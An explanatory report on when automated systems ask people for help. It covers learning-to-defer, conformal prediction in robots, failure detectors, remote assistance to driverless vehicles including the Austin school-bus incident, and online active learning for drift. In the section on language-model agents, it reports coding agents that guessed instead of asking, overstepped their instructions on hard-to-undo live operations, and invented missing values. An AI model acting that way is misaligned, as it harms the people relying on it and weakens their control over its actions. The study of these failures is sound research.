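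In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), each expert also has a fee, and the best choice is the one with the lowest expected total of fee and error cost. Suppose the weld station can call on the inspector, whose fee is 2 and who misses a tenth of defects, or a specialist with an ultrasound scanner, whose fee is 3 and who misses none. If *p* is the probability that a seam is defective, the specialist has the lower expected total when 3 < 2 + 10*p*. The inspector therefore takes seams with *p* from about 0.022 to 0.1, the specialist takes those from 0.1 to 0.4, and the station rejects those above 0.4.

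All these rules let the system ask whenever a review would reduce the expected loss, which may be more often than people can answer. Engineers can instead minimise the loss subject to a limit on the share of cases that go to a person. This is equivalent to adding a penalty to every review and raising it until the requests fit the limit. With a perfect inspector, a penalty of 1 narrows the band from 0.02–0.6 to 0.03–0.4, and a penalty of 2 narrows it to 0.04–0.2. The remaining reviews are those that reduce the loss most. Selective classification also limits the share of cases that a model declines, but it does not model the person who receives them. A limit on the average does not prevent queues when several requests arrive together.

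A system can also look for the answer itself before it interrupts anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses software agents that share one person's attention. For an agent that has finished its other work, the best policy uses two thresholds for the number of failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask. An agent that still has work that does not depend on the answer may do better to ask sooner, presumably because it can keep working while it waits. If many agents follow this policy, the person receives more requests.

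### Conformal prediction for robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction turns a model's raw confidence into a list of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced this approach for robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo. In the paper's example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model proposes four next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each of the five.

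With 100 examples and a 10% error target, calibration works like this:

1. Engineers collect 100 situations of the kind the robot will meet and mark the right option in each.
2. The software gives each situation a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A confidence of 0.30 gives a score of 0.70.
3. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one in position (100 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.9, rounded up to 91. Suppose this score is 0.82.
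4. In use, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.82 = 0.18.

The robot acts if only one option remains and asks the person to choose if there are more. If its confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.30 for the metal one, both options remain and the robot asks. If its confidence is 0.90 for the plastic bowl, no other option can reach the 0.18 threshold, so the robot acts.

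The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If a new situation comes from the same source as the 100 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 101 positions among theirs. The chance that it falls in the lowest 91 is 91/101, or 90.1%, and in those cases the right option is on the list. This holds however good the language model is, but a poor model produces a lower confidence threshold, longer lists and more questions. In one comparison with an 85% target, Google's PaLM-2L needed help in 67% of cases and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 in 86%.

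The 90% figure is an average over many possible calibration sets, and a factory has only one. With 100 examples, the formula Ren and colleagues use gives 99% confidence only that the true rate is above about 82%. Using the score in position 97 as the threshold, instead of the one in position 91, would raise this lower bound to 90%, but the system would ask more questions. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 examples and tightened the threshold in the same way. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the step at which the model had the least confidence in the right option, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

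They tested that version on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a success target of 75%. The arm succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help, but it needed help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials.

Four conditions can break the guarantee:

- **The situations must resemble the examples.** A new product or a rearranged workspace can make the old threshold meaningless.
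- **The person must answer correctly.** Ren and colleagues assume faithful help and leave human error to future work.
- **The description given to the language model must include the relevant objects.** A bowl that the camera missed cannot appear among the options.
- **The robot must be able to carry out the chosen step.** In the kitchen tests, KnowNo arrived at a correct plan in 87% of cases, but the robot completed the task in only 76%.

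Even when all four hold, the guarantee is an average over situations. If a tenth of situations are rare, dangerous ones, a robot could succeed in 99% of ordinary situations and only 9% of dangerous ones and reach 90% overall. A 10% error rate is also much too high for most safety functions, and stricter targets need more data. With 100 examples, any error target below 1 in 101 forces the robot to keep every option and ask every time. A target of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999 examples.

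*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses steps that the robot cannot carry out. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to judge which outcome matches the instruction. "None of the above" is always an option. If one movement remains on the conformal list, the robot performs it. If several options remain, it asks a question, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm.

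The system was calibrated on 80 cases for an 85% target and tested on 40 more. In a cup-placing task, a person had to intervene in 6% of the steps, counting each question as one step. The figure was 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help because several versions of its control model disagreed. In a block-insertion task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%, in the same order.

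The vision-language model was often overconfident. If someone asked for the block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side" and all ten movements led to the right-hand hole, it tended to approve them. Yuan and colleagues therefore had it list possible meanings of the request, including that the person might be left-handed, before it judged the movements. Conformal prediction could have met the target without this step, but the system would have asked more questions than necessary.

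### Unfamiliar cases and impending failure

*Classification with Reject Option* distinguishes between ambiguity, where the evidence fits more than one label (a blurred weld seam), and novelty, where the model has seen little or nothing like the case (a seam in a new alloy). Low confidence often reveals ambiguity, but it is a poor guide to novelty. A classifier with two labels divides all its probability between them, so it might label a photograph of a glove as a sound weld with 99% confidence. Engineers find novel cases by measuring how far an input lies from the training data, or by training a separate detector to recognise when the system is failing.

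A practical advantage of measuring distance from familiar data is that it requires no examples of failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) presents a detector that learns only from successful robot runs and raises an alarm when a run departs too far from them. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) applies a similar approach to a two-armed robot. Its software records the highest abnormality score in each normal run and sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of normal runs would exceed it.

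A run can be unusual without failing, for example because someone left a toolbox in the background. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) therefore adds another check, in which a vision-language model reviews each flagged anomaly and discards the harmless ones. This should reduce unnecessary help requests, though the filter could also discard a real failure.

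*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from failures as well as successes. A small neural network converts the internal activity of a robot's control model into a failure score. This activity looks similar across tasks when the robot is failing. On simulated tasks not used in its training, the detector gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best alternative reached 74%. Measures based on the model's confidence in its movements reached only 54% to 62%, which is further evidence that raw confidence is a poor signal for when to ask for help. The researchers also tested the detector on a real robot arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks.

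SAFE sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction on successful runs, as the two-armed robot does. The resulting guarantee limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. To limit missed failures, engineers need examples of failure, and *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the choice of examples matters. Its warning system missed close to the intended 5% of failures, even when some kinds became more common than in the data. But when the data left out one kind of failure, the miss rate rose as that kind became more frequent.

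False-alarm limits also stop holding when conditions change. The study of the two-armed robot lists worn hardware, sensor drift and changes in operators' behavior as possible causes, all of which are common in factories. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, measured the effect of changed conditions by testing the SAFE detector on a real robot with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures the detector catches. With one control model, SAFE scored an average of 0.41 across nine threshold settings. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73, which implies that about 58% of the runs failed.

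Rajaprakash and colleagues then added runs with deliberate changes, such as extra objects and reworded instructions, to the detector's training and calibration data. Its score rose to 0.54, still well below the score for always predicting failure. With another control model, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. Adding such runs works best if engineers can anticipate how conditions will change, and the detector is still too unreliable to be the only trigger for help.

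An alarm must also come early enough for someone to act on it. In the real-robot examples from SAFE, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped from its gripper. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines a good monitor as one with few false alarms and a short average detection time on failed runs. Lowering the alarm threshold makes alarms come earlier but also causes more false ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines two monitors because robots fail in different ways. One detects erratic changes between successive movement plans. The other uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing, so it can catch a robot that moves smoothly but achieves nothing.

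In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to predict failure before the robot moves. Their monitor estimates the current risk from camera images and then forecasts how the robot's proposed action would change that risk. They report a good balance between accuracy and early warning in simulation and on real robots. For help requests, the useful measure would be how the time between the warning and the failure compares with the time a person needs to respond.

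### Language-model agents that should ask

Software agents built on language models now plan deliveries, staff rotas and maintenance. The information they lack is often something a worker knows but nobody has written down. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an agent that searches maintenance notes and sensor data from industrial machines. In one example, the agent asks the user for clarification, receives an answer and updates its knowledge base. This shows that such an agent can ask, but not how reliably it does so.

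Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured this with 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, and an operator holds the missing facts. For example, the records may give 11:40 as the time by which a vehicle must return, when today it has to be back by 10:00. An optimisation program calculates how much each fact matters:

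regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not)

The regret for a fact is the loss that the agent still risks with its safest plan if it does not learn that fact. It resembles the "cost of acting" in Chow's rule but uses the worst case instead of the average. In one task, on a scale where 1 means a plan that nobody can carry out, the regret for the 10:00 return was 0.353 for an agent that knew only the records and 0.007 for one that already knew the other hidden facts. The value of a question therefore depends on what the agent already knows. Tang and colleagues also included similar facts that had no effect on the best plan, such as an earlier return time for another vehicle, to test whether agents could tell which facts mattered.

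The study tested four language models with a simulated operator that imitated how people reply. When the models received all the facts at the start, 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out. When they had to ask for facts, 58% to 98% of their first plans were impossible. The three models that regularly asked questions discovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of similar but irrelevant ones. This small difference disappeared on the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four, asked roughly 11 questions per large task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

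The test is harsher than most workplaces in that the operator answers only questions about a specific object. "Is there anything else I should know?" gets no useful reply, whereas a real dispatcher would probably mention the early return. But people are also less helpful than researchers often assume. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. An agent that performs well with a talkative simulated user may therefore do worse with a busy person.

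Studies of other tasks also find that agents ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one earlier benchmark on which ten language models consistently asked for too little clarification, and another on which agents tended to invent missing values instead of asking for them. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) points out that ordinary benchmarks encourage this, because an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores as well as one that asked. It scores agents both on asking about every obstacle and on avoiding needless questions.

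*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested whether agents become more careful when a mistake would do more harm, as Chow's rule requires. It ran five combinations of agent and model on 69 tasks in software operations, such as changes to running services, and left some instructions unclear. The agents guessed when they should have asked for confirmation, and their caution barely changed with how much damage an action could do. They overstepped their instructions most often on live operations that are hardest to undo. As one remedy, the study proposes setting limits in the software around the agent, according to how reversible and how far-reaching each action is. Such software could require confirmation before the agent deletes a live database, however confident the agent is.

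## Remote advice and remote control: how the help is given

The form of a system's request for help limits what a person can contribute. A person has the least control over a machine when answering yes or no, more when drawing a path for it, and the most when using a steering wheel. Driverless vehicles are the best-documented case, partly because in February 2026 US senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote help to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

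Six of the seven say they rely on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives information or advice and the vehicle keeps control of its own motion. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, led work on an industry definition published in 2023. Under that definition, the assistant cannot do any driving, and the vehicle alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. Tesla also allows teleoperation, in which a person elsewhere directly controls the vehicle's motion.

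### Five forms of explicit help

The smallest contribution a human agent makes is to confirm a fact. For example, a Waymo car may request confirmation that a passenger is still inside or that a bus has its signals on. For questions about the road, Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) says that the agent sees live images from the exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the recording. The agent sends back only an answer, which the car can weigh against its own evidence.

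Choosing among options gives the remote agent slightly more influence. If traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern, the car may request help identifying which lane they close. The agent sees the same images as the car and selects the closed lane. This removes one route from the car's plans, but the car still controls when it merges and how fast, and it can stop if neither lane looks safe.

Waymo's agents can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path for it to follow. In one of Waymo's examples, a car has to make room for a truck on a narrow, blocked street, and the agent guides it into a private driveway, which it would not normally enter. The car can refuse a proposed path or delay following it. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a car that waited because a cyclist was about to enter the path.

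Approving an action gives a person more authority than drawing a path, even though the machine has already done the planning, because the approval lifts a restriction on what the machine may do. May Mobility says in its reply that its agents can approve driving choices outside the vehicle's "pre-approved driving behavior". A Motional vehicle stops and sends the agent a description of the situation and a plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. The vehicle then checks its surroundings again and moves only if nothing is in the way.

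Driving the machine gives the person the most control. Tesla's operators can first try limited commands, such as moving the car a short distance forwards or backwards, restarting its systems or changing its destination. If nothing else works, they can drive it. The car's software grants access only after checking the connection and the state of the vehicle. Tesla's letter mentions limits on speed and acceleration, but not whether the car would brake for an obstacle that the operator had missed.

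This order ranks the kinds of help by control over motion, not by the harm a mistake could do. A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question can allow a car to move when it would otherwise have stayed still. That error may also be harder for the car to detect than a path drawn through a parked van, because the car's sensors would show that the van blocks the path.

### How Waymo's cars get advice

A request at Waymo goes through these steps:

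1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently continue without help.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent with a certificate for that type of task.
3. The agent studies the scene and answers. Meanwhile, the car keeps making its own decisions, and it usually resolves the question before the answer arrives.
4. If it still needs the answer, the car follows, postpones or rejects the advice.
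5. The agent returns to a common pool and may next help a different car. Waymo logs the exchange.

Like the weld inspector, agents see only the cases that the machine sends them, because they do not watch the cars continuously. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars (see the section on staffing).

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. These figures cover only transmission. The whole exchange, including the time the agent needs to look and answer, takes what Waymo calls "a matter of seconds". If it takes four seconds with a US agent, using an agent abroad adds about 0.2 seconds for the round trip, or 5%.

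A separate US team handles emergencies, including collisions and contact with the police. Waymo does not use remote help to avoid collisions, because signals take too long to reach an agent and return. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old ran out between queuing vehicles, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. An agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb. At 17 mph, a car travels 2.3 metres in the 300 milliseconds that signals take to reach a US agent and return, not counting the agent's reaction time.

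### Remote driving and the effect of delay

Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive. The operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo's nearest equivalent is a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder. An agent can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had not used the tool outside training.

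Aurora rules out remote driving. Its trucks accept no remote steering or braking commands, so an attacker cannot steer or brake them by imitating such commands. However, a truck that cannot move itself has to wait for someone to reach it. Tesla allows remote driving and uses encryption and hardware-based authentication to reduce the added security risk.

Delay matters more in remote driving because the operator is steering the car. The operator reacts to an old image, and the command then takes time to reach the car. With a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction, a car travels 0.45 metres at 2 mph, 2.2 metres at 10 mph and 6.7 metres at 30 mph before even an instant reaction could take effect. A low speed limit therefore makes remote driving over the same connection much safer.

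Delay can also make steering unstable. Suppose a car drifts from side to side once per second, and the operator's corrections take half a second to have an effect. If the operator sees the car on the left and steers right, the car is already on the right when the correction arrives, so the correction pushes it further off course. The same delay does less harm when the car drifts more slowly, because its position changes less before the correction takes effect.

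When a person gives remote advice, the car's own sensors and software still control its steering and braking, so network delay does not slow them. Delay matters if the advice stops being true before the car acts on it. "The left lane is closed" may stay true for hours, but "the crossing is clear" may be wrong a second later. The car can check the scene again before it moves, but this helps only if its sensors and software can recognise what has changed.

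### Senator Markey's inquiry

Markey's 14 questions covered who the remote helpers are, what they can do to a vehicle, and how long communication takes. He also asked how often vehicles request help, how often the answer changes their plans, and whether remote help had contributed to any crash or near miss. His office published its findings in March 2026. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) gives these one-way delays, with a dash where it has no figure:

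| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

Motional's two figures probably differ because video takes longer to process and send than a short instruction. The delays in both directions add up to 380 milliseconds for Motional. If Waymo's delay is the same both ways, its total is about 300 milliseconds for US agents and 500 for agents abroad. The missing worst-case figures matter more than these differences, because a connection with a median delay of 150 milliseconds can still freeze for several seconds once a day. Tesla's missing figures are the most important, because its operators can drive the cars remotely.

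The senator's office considers the range of delays a serious risk. It cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. Zoox replied that its vehicles would not act on outdated guidance that conflicted with reality. Aurora requires that a truck remain safe even if nobody answers. The senator's office objects that this assumes a vehicle can always reach a safe place without guidance.

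Waymo and the senator's office also disagree about distance. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters much more than distance, since its US centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. The office points to the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's agents work and the delay is 100 milliseconds longer. Both observations are consistent with the speed of light in optical fibre, roughly 200,000 kilometres per second. A thousand miles adds only about 8 milliseconds, but the 12,000 kilometres or so between the Philippines and the American Southwest add at least 60. Distance could therefore explain more than half of the extra delay.

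All seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene. Aurora replied only that the frequency varies. May Mobility treated its numbers as confidential and argued that they could mislead because companies measure interventions differently. Nuro cited security and proprietary information, and Tesla cited trade secrets for the questions it left unanswered. Zoox explained when its vehicles ask for help but gave no rate.

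Waymo gave the fullest argument for withholding the number of requests. It wrote that raw counts are a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. This is a reasonable objection, but Markey had also asked what share of requests led to a change in the driving plan. That figure would exclude the requests the cars resolved themselves, but Waymo withheld it too, as a trade secret.

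Motional came closest to an answer. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped vehicles around unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 the share was about 6%. These percentages don't show how much the total number of interactions changed. If there were 100 interactions over a given distance in 2022, 10 of them had other causes. The total over the same distance would have fallen to about 11 if those 10 stayed the same, but risen to about 106 if they grew to 100.

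The companies said little about mistakes by remote helpers. Motional reported no crashes or near misses that remote help had contributed to, while May Mobility and Waymo treated their answers as confidential. Waymo's letter is dated 17 February 2026, five weeks after a remote agent gave a wrong answer that preceded a traffic violation in Austin, Texas. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that the senator had asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and was preparing legislation.

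### The Austin school bus

The public learned what the agent had answered from the safety board. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account of the morning of 12 January 2026:

1. A school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. It had flashing red lights and two extended stop arms, which require traffic in both directions to stop there.
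2. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another vehicle passed in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
6. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

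Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and five of them had human drivers. Unlike the others, the Waymo car had stopped correctly and then left after receiving help.

The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "no" could mean either another kind of vehicle or a school bus with its signals off. An agent who could not see the signals might also have answered "no" if the screen offered no way to say so. The NTSB does not list the available answers. Two separate questions, each with a "cannot tell" option, would have made the answers easier to interpret. The question also did not state that "no" would allow the car to pass the bus.

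Transmission delay probably contributed little. The median delay for Waymo's US centres, one of which is in Michigan, is 150 milliseconds, and the car was standing still. The stop arms were out when the car drove past, so even an image several seconds old should have shown them, unless it was taken before the bus extended them. The time the agent spent looking may have mattered more. Waymo assesses agents on both correctness and handling time, which could encourage quick answers, but the NTSB does not state in its account how long this agent took, what the agent saw, or whether the passing traffic obscured the view.

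The missing cross-check is harder to explain, because every company told Markey that its vehicles could reject unsafe advice. Such checks may mainly compare a proposed movement with physical obstacles, as with the cyclist. The lane past the bus may have been clear, but whether the car could legally use it depended on the signals, and the car had requested help because its own reading of them was uncertain. If the checks work this way, they are weakest on the questions that the car needs a person to answer. The investigation has not established how the car weighed the answer against its own evidence.

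The car could have continued to count its own evidence after the agent replied. Suppose its cameras gave a 90% chance that the signals were active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is still about 16%:

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

That is far too high for driving past a bus that is loading children, when waiting causes only a short delay. If a second agent, whose errors were independent of the first's, also answered "no", it would fall to about 0.4%. But two agents who look at the same unclear image may make the same mistake, so the car might do better to wait until the bus moves or its own view improves.

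Waymo had recently corrected a different fault around school buses. Software released in August 2025 could make a car stop for a bus, determine that it was in the bus's way, and drive on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that Markey asked to investigate. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks before the event in Austin. The recall report does not mention remote assistance. The update stopped cars from prioritizing getting out of the way over waiting, but a remote agent's answer could still lead a car to pass a bus.

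Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is also investigating a similar event in Austin on 25 March 2026. In November, the regulator began examining whether the recall was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents under review came after Waymo had finished the update. In *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, St-Pierre (2026) reports Waymo's response that it has received no school-bus citation since March. Neither report gives the number of incidents that involved a remote agent.

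The NTSB's preliminary account gives no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027.

### Freight, warehouses, ports and mines

Aurora's freight trucks use remote advice. A truck may request help at an unusual road closure, and a specialist in Texas or Pennsylvania advises it, much as a dispatcher advises a human driver. If no answer comes, the truck has to keep itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

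Industrial machines differ widely in how much delay they can tolerate. A warehouse picking robot that cannot separate two overlapping boxes can send an image to a remote worker, who marks the box to pick. The robot plans its own movement and can reject a point that it cannot reach. It stands still while it waits, so a slow answer reduces output but not safety. For example, if the robot makes 600 picks per hour and asks for help with 2% of them, it makes 12 requests. If each answer takes 10 seconds, the robot waits for two minutes in total, and a transmission delay of 300 milliseconds per exchange accounts for less than four seconds of that.

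A remote crane operator in a port controls motion directly, but the load swings slowly. A container on 20 metres of cable takes about nine seconds to swing back and forth, so a half-second delay is only about 6% of a swing. Delay matters more near the ground. A container descending at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres during that delay, which is enough to cause a hard landing, so the crane needs to slow down before contact.

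In an underground mine, remote operation keeps people away from falling rock. A loader driving at 10 kilometres per hour covers 1.4 metres in half a second, which may be more than the space between the machine and the tunnel wall. Some mines therefore let software steer the loader through the tunnel using onboard sensors, and have a remote operator fill the bucket. Filling it takes more judgement because every rock pile is different, but the machine moves slowly enough for the operator to correct a mistake.

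## Updating the system from experts' labels and operators' corrections

A system in operation can learn from the labels that experts give its data and from the corrections that operators make to its movements. For example, a picking robot that needs a remote worker's help every day to separate the same kind of overlapping boxes could learn from the worker's answers and need help less often. Learning also helps a system stay accurate when the data or process drifts. But an update that fixes one mistake can introduce another, so engineers need a way to test updates before relying on them.

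### Drift and the cost of labels

Suppose a model in a chemical plant monitors a pump. The motor normally draws 40 amps, and the model has learned that 46 amps means a blocked pipe. The plant then switches to a thicker raw material, and the motor draws 46 amps even when the pipe is clear. The meaning of the reading has changed, so the model raises false alarms. *CADM* (Hu, Liu and He, 2023) calls this change real drift. In virtual drift, only the mix of readings changes. For example, the pump may run faster in summer and produce readings that the model has rarely seen, but those readings mean the same as before.

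Software can detect virtual drift by comparing new readings with old ones. It also needs labels to detect real drift. It can detect that the current has risen to 46 amps, but somebody has to check whether the pipe is blocked. The method in *CADM* updates a copy of the model with a few new labels and compares the copy's predictions with the original's. If the new labels contradict the old ones, the predictions change sharply, and the software starts again with a new model.

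Hu and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which every correct label periodically switched to its opposite. With labels for a fifth of the data, one type of model scored 49.8% without drift detection and 86.9% with it. Another detector, which used the model's predictions instead of true labels, scored 51.9%. Reversing every label is an extreme test, since drift in a plant usually changes the meaning of only some readings.

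Experts can label only a fraction of a plant's data because the plant produces readings much faster than people can judge them. One reading per second gives 28,800 readings in an eight-hour shift. If an engineer needs 20 seconds for each, labelling them all takes 160 hours. Labels can also arrive late, for instance if nobody can confirm that a bearing is worn until a technician opens the pump weeks later. Liu, Hu and He (2023), in *Real-time Safety Assessment of Dynamic Systems in Non-stationary Environments*, list scarce labels and delays among the field's open problems. They also name common causes of drift in factories, such as worn machines, new raw materials and changes to the production line.

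### Online active learning on a submersible

Active learning reduces the amount of labeling people must do by letting the system choose which cases they label. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In pool-based learning, the system chooses from a stored collection, such as last year's recordings. In stream-based learning, samples arrive one at a time, and the system decides immediately whether to request a label for each one. Safety monitoring mostly needs the stream-based version, also called online active learning, because a warning is of little use after the event.

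The third deployment study in *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* applies this method to data from the Jiaolong, a Chinese submersible that carries a crew into the deep sea. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Online Active Broad Learning Approach for Real-Time Safety Assessment*, describe a system that estimates how safe the vessel is and asks an expert about selected readings. The process has five steps:

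1. The sensors send a new set of readings, and the model predicts a safety level.
2. A query rule decides whether a label would be valuable.
3. The system checks whether any of its labelling budget remains. A budget of 5% on 30,000 readings allows 1,500 labels, or just over eight hours of work at 20 seconds each.
4. If both conditions hold, an expert labels the reading.
5. The model updates itself with the label before the next reading arrives.

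Liu and colleagues use an asymmetric query rule, which treats safety levels differently. A simple rule of this kind might request a label for a "safe" prediction when the model's confidence is below 70%, but for an "unsafe" one when it is below 95%. If unsafe readings are rare, a uniform rule could use nearly the whole labeling budget on safe ones, and the model would learn little about unsafe conditions. The asymmetric rule collects more examples of the rare class.

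### Why a broad learning system updates quickly

A label helps with the next reading only if the model can learn from it immediately. Liu and colleagues use a broad learning system, whose simple structure makes this possible. The system sets most of its weights at random and never changes them. It fits only the last layer, for which an exact solution exists, whereas an ordinary neural network adjusts several layers of weights in many small steps.

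Lei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Online-BLS*, describe how it works. The system multiplies the sensor readings by fixed random numbers to produce one set of features, then transforms those features with a curved function to produce more. Each feature is a different mixture of the readings, so some mixtures will probably help to separate safe conditions from unsafe ones. The system then finds the output weights *W* by ridge regression:

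*W* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*Y*

*A* has one row for each past reading and one column for each feature. Each row of *Y* has a 1 in the column for that reading's correct safety level and 0 in the others. *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that discourages large weights, so that a few noisy readings do not distort the result. The formula gives the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights.

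When a new label arrives, the system does not have to solve this again from the beginning. If *P* stands for (*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹, *x* for the new reading's features and *y* for its label, the update is:

*K* = *Px* / (1 + *x*ᵀ*Px*)

new *W* = *W* + *K*(*y* − *x*ᵀ*W*)

new *P* = *P* − *Kx*ᵀ*P*

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and *K* determines how far each weight moves to correct it. *P* summarises the features of all earlier readings, so the system doesn't need to keep those readings. The updated weights are the same as if the system had refitted the model to all the data.

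For example, suppose a model has a single feature that always equals 1. With λ = 1 and three readings labelled 1, the weight is 0.75. A fourth reading labelled 0 gives *K* = 0.2, so the new weight is 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.6. Refitting to all four readings also gives 0.6.

The amount of calculation depends on the number of features but not on the number of past readings. The submersible models described below use a random vector functional-link network, a close relative of the broad learning system. It combines the 24 sensor readings with 100 random features, so three safety levels require only 124 × 3 = 372 output weights. Lei and colleagues reduce the work further and avoid rounding errors by updating a triangular factor of the matrix instead of its inverse. Engineers can also add features later, and *HiER-BLS* (2026) gives an exact update for this.

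Fitting all past data exactly is a disadvantage when the data drift. In the single-feature example, *K* is 1/5 for the fourth reading and 1/1,001 for the thousandth, so each new label has less effect than the last. Lei and colleagues multiply the summary of past data by a decay factor so that old readings count for less. Hu, Liu and He (2025), in *Lite-RVFL*, instead give each new reading 1.003 times the weight of the one before. They calculate that the latest 500 readings have about 80% of the total weight, but the effective share is closer to 95% because their formula applies the weights before squaring the errors.

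### Results from a recorded dive

Hu and colleagues tested Lite-RVFL on 30,000 sets of sensor readings, including carbon dioxide, oxygen, thrust and tilt, from a Jiaolong dive on 19 March 2017. Each set had a stored label of safe, generally safe or unsafe. The criteria for these labels changed with depth, which caused real drift. The model trained on the first 200 sets, then predicted the labels of the rest in order, receiving the stored label after each prediction.

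Without drift handling, the model was right 87.71% of the time. Its accuracy fell at around the 4,000th, 10,000th and 15,000th readings and recovered slowly. Lite-RVFL reached 98.73% accuracy and took 11.48 seconds to process the whole stream, or about 0.4 milliseconds per reading. Retraining the model after a drift alarm also worked, but the results depended heavily on the detector. With a sensitive detector, the model was retrained 22 times and reached 98.06%. With another, which missed the largest drift, it reached 90.15%.

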